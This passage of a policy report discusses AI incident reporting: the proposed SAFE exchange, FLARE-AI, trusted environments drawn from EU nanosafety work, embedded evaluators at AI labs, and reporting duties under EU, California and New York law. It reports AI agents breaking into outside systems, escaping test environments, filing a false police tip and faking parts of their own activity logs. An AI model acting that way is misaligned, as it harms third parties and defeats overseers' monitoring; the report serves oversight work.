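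According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or continues probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. The third category is a good addition because it makes the decision to let a suspicious run continue reportable in itself. OpenAI's staff made such a decision on 27 June, although it isn't clear whether the agents were probing a live target at the time.

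Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a developer must report a breach even if its agent apparently mistook the target for a simulation. The false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify because the agent used a public form in the ordinary way, and so may not have accessed anything without authorisation.

Members would also report certain near misses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports. An agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. Even when one succeeds, he says, there may be no software patch to issue or vulnerability to catalogue, so the existing channels for security flaws don't suit the problem.

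After an incident, members would have to keep the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its calls to outside tools, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. With these, an analyst could tell whether the agent stole a password or someone left one accessible to it by mistake.

The draft sets these deadlines, of which Cybersecurity Dive reports the second:

| Deadline | Action |
|---|---|
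| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on the remedy |

OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the deadlines had run from that date, Services Australia would have heard almost at once, and SAFE by 18 August. The public would have had a preliminary account by 11 September, 12 days before the breach actually became public. But the timetable, like a legal deadline, would not have made OpenAI find the breach sooner.

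SAFE would compare the reports, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and recommend improvements. Where appropriate, it would publish tests, detection rules and model configurations that other organisations could reuse.

SAFE's promoters compare it with NASA's aviation scheme. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the software around an agent, which records everything the agent does, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison mixes two institutions, since NTSB investigators study flight recorders after accidents, while NASA mostly collects people's own accounts of events in which nobody was hurt. SAFE would do both jobs. Its most serious reports would concern events that harmed an outside organisation, the kind for which NASA offers pilots no confidentiality.

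### SAFE and the six questions

SAFE could not punish anyone, but it offers no legal protection either. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter from a company that sells AI agents, quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish adds that an injured company's lawyers could demand the same records that a member preserves for SAFE. This matters more for near misses than for serious breaches, because American companies must already keep relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. Nobody expects one after a near miss, so the developer might otherwise have deleted the logs. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share.

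The alliance looks less neutral on competition and sales. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that might report. Hugging Face was the victim of the best-known incident. Its presence is useful because victims should have a say in the rules, but OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to send a candid account of that breach to an exchange that Hugging Face helped design. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the process would cover incidents with both commercial and open-source systems, but the alliance campaigns for open models, whose files anyone can download and adapt. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls them foundational to secure AI. Developers of closed models may wonder whether the alliance would use their incidents as an argument against them.

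The Linux Foundation proposes to keep the platform neutral through independent governance, with representatives from across the field. That could work if SAFE had its own staff, only they could read the raw reports, and members received only the de-identified results. TinyFish says SAFE lacks an independent holder of the data and a governance structure, among other things. Who would pay for the staff is also unsettled.

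The drafters know cloud systems and computer security well, but the companies with the most experience of training frontier models are mostly absent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when the draft appeared, although the draft followed break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, but they probably couldn't pass a warning from the Forum to SAFE, because the Forum's list of permitted uses does not include passing information to another exchange.

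Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still not members in October. Asked about OpenAI, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that some big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of others. He didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them. He also conceded that companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest. OpenAI supports reporting rules set by law, so its absence does not mean that it opposes reporting.

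SAFE has changed little in public since August. In September, the alliance's website still presented it as a request for comments. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which announced on 19 October that the software company had joined the alliance, does not mention SAFE. Companies can therefore join the alliance without taking on a duty to report.

### Governments as observers

Under the draft, government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This is the main criticism made in CircleID by Gabriel Accascina, the former UN official whose report to NASA appears above. He finds no equivalent in SAFE to NASA, a public institution with no commercial interest. He wants public bodies to help decide how SAFE classifies incidents, designs its tests and distributes its lessons, because these choices will determine what counts as an incident. He doesn't want governments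 to have a veto or access to confidential reports.

He proposes the OECD, which already monitors AI incidents and has a common reporting framework, and the United Nations, whose new scientific panel on AI needs evidence. Another candidate, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, could share lessons with countries where SAFE has no members. He also wants companies in those countries to have fair access to the trial phase, because the founding members' categories and habits will be hard to change later.

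His other criticism is that the draft leaves room to withhold findings for reasons of safety, and he asks whose safety that means. Members publish their own preliminary reports "when appropriate", and security, legal and investigative constraints may delay them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Almost any embarrassing incident also raises a legal question, so a company could often justify a delay. OpenAI already exercises this kind of discretion. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, in its review of old records, lets an affected organisation decide whether to be named and otherwise publishes a general account. This is considerate towards victims, but OpenAI still decides how much detail the account gives.

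Accascina's rule, that reports stay confidential and lessons become public, would reverse the presumption. Suppose three members report that agents escaped through the same component of their test environments. SAFE would keep the members' names and transcripts confidential and publish a test for the fault. It could delay publication if the test would help attackers before the component's maker had fixed the fault, but it would have to record the reason and set a date to review the decision. The members could correct mistakes in the draft, but they could not block publication just because a customer might guess who they were.

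Members may object that they contribute the reports while outsiders benefit from the lessons. Accascina replies that people outside the membership also build and run AI agents, and that outsiders who repeat mistakes the members already understand will eventually harm the members too. This is persuasive for warnings about shared software, but less so for a lesson that mainly helps a rival. Companies also have little reason to join a platform that offers members nothing exclusive. One compromise would be to give members the details early and publish the lesson a few weeks later.

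### Whether industry builds faster

Accascina partly accepts the objection that companies can act while governments are still negotiating. SAFE's draft appeared eight days after the alliance formed, whereas NASA's aviation scheme began work 16 months after the crash of TWA Flight 514. NIST took from May to November 2026 just to publish the findings of its workshop on AI incidents.

But writing a draft is the quick part. By 16 October the US agencies had named two centres to which a developer could report, while SAFE, as far as is publicly known, had received no reports. INPO is better evidence for the reply. The nuclear industry had it running within a year of the Three Mile Island accident and later built an inspection system covering every American reactor. It did this while a strong regulator oversaw the industry and every operator was a member of INPO.

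Accascina draws on the early internet to warn against moving too fast. He contributed to the US government's 1998 Green Paper on managing internet names and addresses. The process led to ICANN, the private non-profit that coordinates them. He thinks private leadership was the right choice, but that it was a mistake to assume international legitimacy could easily come later. That legitimacy took until 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of the system. He argues that a commitment to wide participation would add one sentence to SAFE's draft now, but would be much harder to add once the exchange is running.

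The example also supports the other side, because internet addresses kept working throughout the dispute. But an incident exchange depends more on goodwill than the address system did. A company had to use the internet's addresses whether or not it approved of ICANN, while it can decline to send SAFE a report.

### FLARE-AI

All the exchanges for developers rely on companies to report their own failures, but outside researchers find many flaws too. An attack that works on one AI model often works on others, so a researcher who discovers one may need to warn a dozen developers, each with its own reporting form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that this could take a day or more. Many researchers post the flaw on social media instead.

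FLARE-AI, an open-source system released as a demonstration in mid-2026, prepares one report for many recipients. Its designers compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. A few opening questions sort an event as a vulnerability or an incident, so the reporter does not have to decide. Only six fields are compulsory, but people with more to say can fill in up to 30. The system then suggests developers, security agencies and databases that the problem affects, and the reporter chooses among them. It also produces the report in a format that recipients' software can read.

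FLARE-AI avoids some of the difficulties that SAFE faces. It passes reports on rather than judging them, so it has less need for independent governance, and researchers can use it without joining anything. Anthropic and Google, both absent from SAFE's alliance, were among the companies consulted. The main limitation in the demonstration was that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, so researchers still had to send the file to the others themselves.

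Even if a report reached every recipient, some could ignore it. Easier sending could also bring more duplicates and false alarms, and 12 organisations might each spend an hour checking the same mistaken claim. Secrets would also be harder to keep. At the 2 percent chance of a leak per recipient used earlier, a report sent to 12 recipients has about a 22 percent chance of leaking.

FLARE-AI also does little for failures that leave no trace outside the developer. A researcher could use it to warn every developer about a jailbreak. Services Australia could also have used it to report that an agent had entered its portal, but it did not know this had happened until OpenAI wrote to it.

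## Trusted environments between developers and regulators

NASA's scheme, INPO and SAFE mostly deal with incidents and near misses. A trusted environment should help earlier, while a product is still in development and its maker has only a doubt or an odd test result. The idea comes from European research on nanomaterials, whose particles or fibres typically measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size, a familiar substance can affect the body in unexpected ways that standard chemical tests may miss.

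### The European nanosafety projects

Three EU-funded projects developed the idea. NANoREG began in 2013 and had almost 90 partners in Europe, Brazil and South Korea, while ProSafe had 11 partners, according to RIVM (2018), the Dutch public health institute. The two projects checked whether existing tests suited nanomaterials under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, and developed new ones where essential methods were missing (Van Teunenbroek, Baker and Dijkzeul, *Towards a more effective and efficient governance and regulation of nanomaterials*, 2017). NanoReg2 then tried to connect the design of safer materials with the work of regulators. It involved 42 organisations in more than 15 countries and ended in February 2019, RIVM says.

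Under NanoReg2, developers would practise safe-by-design, which means looking for risks while they can still change the material, the production process or the way people will use the product. Regulators would practise regulatory preparedness. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *JRC Posts Report on Workshop on Regulatory Preparedness for Innovation in Nanotechnology*, participants at an October 2017 workshop defined this as learning about innovations in time, checking whether existing law covers all their safety aspects, and starting to revise the law if it does not.

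The OECD's *Moving Towards a Safe(r) Innovation Approach (SIA) for More Sustainable Nanomaterials* (2020) combines the two practices into a "Safe(r) Innovation Approach". The "r" is in brackets because some experts preferred "safer", arguing that nobody can achieve absolute safety. The approach depends on developers telling regulators about unfinished products, which developers have good reasons not to do. The proposed remedy is a trusted environment, which the OECD describes as a physical or virtual space where industry, government and, "as appropriate", others can exchange knowledge and views on new technologies.

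The fullest earlier account is *Implementation of Safe-by-Design for Nanomaterial Development and Safe Innovation* (Kraegeloh, Suarez-Merino and colleagues, 2018), which defines a trusted environment as an information platform for innovators and regulators, governed by an organisation independent of both. A company could search the platform's database for known hazards of a material, discuss a problem in the forum, or look up validated information. Members could also meet in person. The governing body would be an association, which can raise money from its members, or a foundation, which is easier to keep independent.

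Kraegeloh and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to explain why companies withhold information under most conditions. They nevertheless want participation to be voluntary, at least at first, and suggest a safe-by-design label as a reward. The label might persuade companies to join, but a company could display it and still withhold its most worrying results.

### Three conditions for speaking freely

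The 2018 paper sets out three legal principles for the platform.

The paper calls for confidentiality to have a stronger basis than a non-disclosure agreement, but doesn't say what that basis should be. Under such an agreement, if a competitor obtains a small company's formula, the company has to sue for damages after the secret is out. A contract also can't override a court order or a law that gives the public access to government records. A statute could give stronger protection. The OECD is less demanding and counts non-disclosure agreements among the acceptable safeguards.

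In a trusted environment, participants may see each other's roles, such as "toxicologist at a coatings company", but not their exact identities. This anonymity lets a company ask about a problem without revealing that it has one. It is harder to maintain once the discussion turns to a specific formula, and it ends if the participants meet.

Participants' statements would not be binding, and participants would not be liable for them. Kraegeloh and colleagues consider this especially relevant for regulators, who may fear setting a precedent or appearing to favour one company. If a regulator says "I doubt we would need a longer study", the agency can still demand the study later. Likewise, a company can guess at the cause of an incident without making an admission.

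The third condition makes a regulator's opinion less valuable to developers, because the opinion does not bind the regulator. A company that spends its budget on the test a regulator suggested may have to pay for another one. The OECD adds a requirement for a code of conduct on handling the information, which might help with such disputes, and suggests that an independent organisation could mediate.

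### How it differs from a platform and a sandbox

A trusted environment includes the regulator in the conversation, whereas a neutral platform usually keeps the regulator at a distance, as NASA does when it removes pilots' names before reporting a hazard. Developers can learn what evidence the authorities will want, and the authorities can learn which products are coming. The host organisation still needs to pass the same tests of neutrality as a platform.

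A regulatory sandbox involves actual use of a product or method. *Accelerating Advanced Materials Innovation with New Approach Methodologies* describes sandboxes as controlled environments for experimentation under regulatory supervision. For example, a company might coat 50 door handles in one hospital while the regulator temporarily relaxes a rule and monitors the results. In a trusted environment, participants only exchange information, and every rule stays in force. A company could sensibly use a trusted environment to find out whether a sandbox trial would be safe. Official support for sandboxes grew when the European Commission proposed common principles for them on 9 September 2026.

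### An unexpected result in a coating

Imagine a company with 14 employees that is developing a water-repellent spray for windows. In a laboratory test, rats exposed to the mist for five days have four times as many inflammatory cells in their lungs as unexposed rats. An earlier test of the particles alone found no such effect. The company makes 200 kilograms a year for its own trials, and REACH requires registration only at one tonne a year or more, so the chemicals authorities might never see the result.

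The particles' new surface treatment may be toxic, but the solvent or the size of the droplets could also be responsible. Something similar happened in Germany in 2006, when about 100 people had breathing problems after using a sealing spray called Magic Nano. The government's risk assessment institute later concluded that the product contained no nanoparticles.

The company could begin in the forum, identified only as a coatings developer:

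> Our spray caused more lung inflammation in rats than the particles alone. Has anyone seen this with a similar surface treatment? Could the solvent or the droplet size explain it?

A regulator may have seen the same pattern in another company's confidential file. She can't reveal the file, but she can suggest testing the liquid without the particles. If the company wants more specific advice, it can ask for a closed meeting with the chemicals agency and the workplace safety authority, where it would show them the formula, the laboratory's methods and the raw data. The agency might reply that it would probably want a 28-day study before the spray went on sale.

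In the meantime the company must protect the employees who handle the spray, because talking to a regulator in confidence does not suspend an employer's duties.

The agency could check whether its rules require testing the mist as well as the powder. If they do not, it could start drafting guidance without naming the company. It could also compare the result with anything other developers had told it. It could not use the company's guess about the cause as an admission or give the formula to a rival.

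If the liquid without particles inflames the lungs just as much, the particles are probably not the cause. The company and the agency can both learn this without an accident. The company can then change the solvent, and the agency knows that its rules on sprays may need more attention than its rules on nanomaterials.

### What the projects built

NanoReg2 tested safe-by-design with companies. Six introduced it, with favourable results, according to StatNano's *Nanotechnology Companies Share Experience with Safe-By-Design* (2021). NanoGap, for instance, halved its silver waste, and Nanomakers reduced its explosion risk and its workers' exposure. But these trials of safer design don't show that a company will tell a regulator about a worrying result.

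The project's work on the trusted environment produced mainly documents. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, lists the deliverables in its entry *Development and implementation of Grouping and Safe-by-Design approaches within regulatory frameworks*. They include a blueprint for trusted environments at each stage of development and a study of whether companies could assemble safety dossiers before the law requires them. According to the project's report for the period to February 2019, also on CORDIS, it was still an open question whether important organisations would accept regulatory preparedness.

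Later work suggests that the idea stayed at this stage. In 2021, Soeteman-Hernández, Sutcliffe and colleagues were still exploring the concept in *Modernizing innovation governance to meet policy ambitions through trusted environments*. In December 2022, the successor project Gov4Nano listed putting regulatory preparedness into operation among the "solutions needed" in its *Memorandum Risk Governance in development of advanced materials*. There is no public evidence that the three projects left behind a working trusted environment of the kind described in 2018. There is also no count of companies that disclosed a doubt through one, and no known case in which such a disclosure prevented harm.

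Participants in an OECD workshop in December 2019 named several obstacles to trusted environments. Companies feared leaks to competitors, nobody had settled who would be liable for what, and no formal process existed. Regulators had little time and could not always give useful answers to safety questions. Without useful answers, developers have less reason to share, because they accept the risk of disclosure partly to get them.

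The closest working examples are inside public agencies. The European Medicines Agency has an Innovation Task Force for early, informal discussions with developers. The OECD also mentions the Food Safety Authority of Ireland. In October 2018, a consortium of 12 institutes and companies met the task force about nanoparticles for tracking therapeutic cells in the body. *Regulatory aspects of a nanomaterial for imaging therapeutic cells* reports that the consortium asked how the agency would classify the particles and what evidence of quality, efficacy and safety it would require.

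The task force belongs to the regulator, so it would not meet the 2018 paper's requirement of an independent governing organisation. It may still work because developers cannot sell a medicine without approval and so want to know early what the agency will require. The maker of a window spray needs no comparable approval and has less reason to approach a regulator.

SweNanoSafe is a government-mandated Swedish platform for continuing dialogue on nanosafety. A report from Karolinska Institutet covers early warning signals and collaboration on nanosafety, but the platform appears to be more a place for general discussion than a channel for unpublished test results.

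### When the regulator learns of a serious danger

Suppose the coating company's further tests show that the surface treatment itself scars the lungs, and the regulator knows that another company already sells a spray containing it. Kraegeloh and colleagues include no exception to confidentiality for such a case. If the regulator kept its promise literally, people would keep inhaling the spray.

The regulator should act on the danger despite the promise of confidentiality. That promise protects the company's identity, formula and plans, and the regulator can usually act without revealing any of them. It can buy the spray in a shop, test it, and demand data from the seller. If people could be badly hurt before the results arrive, it should warn the public at once, even if some readers then guess who supplied the information. REACH already allows the European Chemicals Agency to disclose confidential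 information when urgent action is essential to protect health or the environment.

An absolute promise would also be easy to abuse. A company that expected trouble could tell the regulator about the danger in confidence, then call any later action a breach. The OECD says its approach does not replace existing regulations, so a company with a legal duty to report a danger could not meet that duty by mentioning the danger in a private forum.

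An exception to confidentiality may keep away the companies with the worst results. The California Supreme Court faced the same problem with psychotherapists in *Tarasoff* (1976). It held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person, even though patients might confide less as a result. Companies can at least plan around an exception they know about. NASA tells pilots in advance that reports of accidents and crimes lose their confidentiality, and a trusted environment could likewise tell companies that confidentiality won't cover a serious danger to people already exposed.

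If nobody outside the laboratory is exposed, the regulator can wait while the company repeats its test. But it shouldn't wait indefinitely, because a company that abandons a toxic coating has no reason to publish the result, and another company may develop the same coating. The participants could agree at the start that the regulator will publish a de-identified warning after a set period, such as a year.

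### Capture, small companies and the public

Regulators who meet developers regularly may come to see risks as the developers do, which political scientists call capture. *Trust as Glue in Nanotechnology Governance Networks* (2011) found signs of a subtle form of capture. Dialogues can build trust and mutual responsibility, but they can also affect what participants regard as "sayable and thinkable". The paper relies on three short case studies, so it shows how this can happen but not how often.

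Regulators can limit developers' influence by logging meetings with them and having officials who did not attend decide on the company's application. This is a better safeguard than avoiding meetings, because regulators would then depend on the finished dossier, which the developer also writes. However, a small agency may have only one specialist in the subject, and then it has to either let that person decide or leave the decision to someone with less expertise.

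Small companies could gain the most from a trusted environment, since they can rarely afford their own toxicologists and regulatory lawyers. They may also be the least likely to use one. According to the OECD workshop, regulators find them harder to reach, and according to an earlier workshop, many plan to sell an invention to a larger company before its safety becomes a concern. If large companies get most of the meetings, they also get most of the informal advice. The host could reduce this advantage by keeping access free and publishing general answers, such as "test the mist as well as the powder".

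The 2018 definition does not include the public, although consumers and workers will breathe in the products. Kraegeloh and colleagues expect their approach to make innovation more transparent and so increase public trust, but they don't explain how confidential conversations would do this. *Safe by Design for nanomaterials* (2021) instead expresses the hope that civil society groups will take part in decisions on product safety and social utility.

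These conversations take place before any such decision, so the public can still have its say when the regulator writes a rule or the product comes up for approval. That only partly answers the objection, because by then the regulator and the company may have agreed on which tests matter, and a product like the window spray may never need approval. The host could publish the number of meetings, their general subjects and any rules that changed as a result. A consumer representative bound by the same confidentiality could also attend, though companies might then say less.

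### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. The evaluators would see models in training, as well as problems that might never become public incidents, so the plan has some features of a trusted environment.

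Anthropic has carried out part of its pledge. It has given six employees of METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

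OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of employee-level access. The published details of one arrangement at each company support that argument.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
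| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
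| Talks with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or other evidence establishes it |

METR's access also has limits. Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models are off limits.

The rule about staff at OpenAI resembles the 2018 paper's condition that statements should not be binding. An engineer can speculate about a fault without her guess appearing in a report as the company's position. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm what she said. If it declines, Apollo may disclose this and explain how it limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

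The employees have no protection comparable to anonymity. OpenAI dismissed three in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account, but whoever is right, engineers who fear for their jobs are unlikely to volunteer their doubts.

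The evaluators are also not fully independent, because the companies choose them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will carry out evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

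Anthropic's arrangement with METR differs from a trusted environment mainly because no regulator takes part. Anthropic compares it to the examiners regulators station permanently in the biggest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only persuade and publish. The arrangement will help governments prepare only if they learn something from METR's reports.

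In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, access to new models before and after release. The institute would test the models and advise the companies on safety, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. The institute had no power to regulate either company, but the agreements involved a public body before a product was on sale.

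Embedded evaluators may also learn of a serious danger in confidence. METR could publish a warning, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, has a lower level of access and needs the company's approval to publish. This restriction is partly justified, because details of such a danger could help an attacker. But SecureBio would still need a way to warn a government privately if Anthropic refused to act, and Reuters did not mention one in its account of the access levels.

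## Compulsory and voluntary reporting

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted outside evaluators voluntarily, and SAFE could bind only the companies that join it. A legal duty also applies to companies that would rather stay silent. It makes competition fairer, because no company can lawfully look safer by reporting less. But lawmakers have to define reportable events before they happen, which is hard when the technology is new. A voluntary channel lets the companies with the most to hide stay out, but it can accept any report that someone thinks is worth sending, and people may write more frankly if the report can't lead to a fine.

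### Voluntary schemes for nanomaterials

In September 2006 the British environment department, Defra, asked companies that made or used engineered nanomaterials to report what they knew about the materials' properties, hazards and uses. The scheme ran for two years and drew about a dozen submissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a similar programme in January 2008. By December, 29 companies and trade associations had sent basic information on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to the more demanding part of the programme, which could involve new tests. The EPA estimated in its interim report that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported.

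Snir (2013), in *Governance by Disclosure*, reviewed governments' efforts to collect information on nanotechnology and found that the types of data they asked for were inadequate for assessing health risks. The companies that did take part may therefore not have helped much. Governments also made little effort to publish what they received, so a company that contributed could expect to learn little from the others.

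Several governments then made reporting mandatory. Since 2013, France has required an annual declaration from anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form. In the first year, more than 670 organisations filed over 3,400 declarations. Denmark and Belgium also set up registers, and in 2017 the EPA adopted a rule requiring companies to report once on the nanomaterials they handled.

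The French and British figures are not directly comparable, because the French register counts every company along the supply chain and collects different information, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it. The duty to report did less to improve the quality of reports than to increase their number. The French agency that runs the register later found that many declarations described the materials poorly or incompletely. These schemes also collected facts about products, not accounts of failures. If companies would not volunteer the size of their particles, they were even less likely to volunteer an embarrassing test result.

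### Crash reports from automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. With automated driving, the car drives itself; with advanced driver assistance, it steers and brakes but the driver must supervise. The order applies if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. At first, companies had to report serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or sent someone to hospital, within one day and minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

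NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months. It listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them Teslas, and 130 crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA warned readers not to compare companies on these figures. Tesla's cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some rivals learned of a crash only if a customer complained. A duty to report known crashes can therefore make a company with better monitoring look less safe. The order also did not collect the distance each fleet had driven.

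NHTSA has amended the order several times. A revision that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only notable result was a towed vehicle, and it set a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor crashes of automated vehicles. The last two changes probably removed many uninformative reports, although a minor crash can have the same cause as a fatal one.

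Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has made this request for most of its reports. The public can then learn that a crash occurred, but not which software was running or what the car did.

A company can file a report on time and still mislead, as the robotaxi company Cruise did. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day but left the dragging out of both that report and the follow-up ten days later. California's motor vehicle department, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended the company's driverless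 permits on 24 October.

Cruise later paid NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. In November 2024 it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. These sums were small compared with what the company lost when its service stopped. The penalties depended on video that showed what the reports had left out. A regulator that receives a written summary of an AI agent's behaviour has no comparable evidence unless it can also demand the logs.

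### The AI duties compared

The table lists the main duties in Europe and the United States as of December 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, do not apply yet.

| Law | Who reports | What event | To whom | How soon | Confidential? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
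| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, with exceptions | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
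| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | The same | The national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Yes, with exceptions | The same, for most providers |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
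| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The same four kinds | DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Trade secrets, at least, under the general records law | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's voluntary code of practice defines "undue delay" more precisely. Companies that sign it promise to send a first report within two days of learning that a model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The high-risk rules also let a provider send an incomplete report first. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty of this kind for severe AI incidents.

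California's enacted law gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, although an analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly describes the deadline as 15 days "of the incident". In a case like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took 72 days to find, the difference is more than two months. The committee's analysis defines a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

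The penalties also differ greatly. The law firm O'Melveny notes that California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report but do not face that fine. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum would be €300 million. Beyond incident reports, large developers in California must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, usually every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

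### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

At a state hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

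The explanation lies in the four kinds of critical safety incident, which Illinois's SB 315 also adopts. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine them one by one. Three require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to a catastrophe, and nobody was injured. The fourth requires none, but it applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
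- It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
- The manner in which it did so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. In July, they were unsure about the first, since nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Some evidence that they had came in late August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. State officials did not have that evidence at the hearing two weeks earlier.

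The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited financial damage and several more things would have to happen before it led to 50 deaths. The officials' reading is therefore defensible, but it exposes a flaw in the law. A report is supposed to prompt an investigation, yet a developer often has to investigate an incident before it can tell whether its model was deceptive or the risk had grown. Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report but would not require either.

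Even if the breach had qualified, a report would have given California little. OpenAI recognised its part in the breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline, if it had applied, would have fallen on 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either deadline. Arnold and Llerena say existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. They want reports to cover how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, whether the company had seen similar events before, and when it planned to restart the models.

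According to GovAI, OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, which gave them more information than California received. The notice does not prove that the law required one, because the European definition also depends on serious harm and a company may report as a precaution. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. OpenAI's competitors could therefore learn nothing from such a notice.

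California can't easily tell whether companies are obeying its law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". If a law covers very few events, a lack of reports may mean either that no reportable event has happened or that companies have failed to report one.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen its AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

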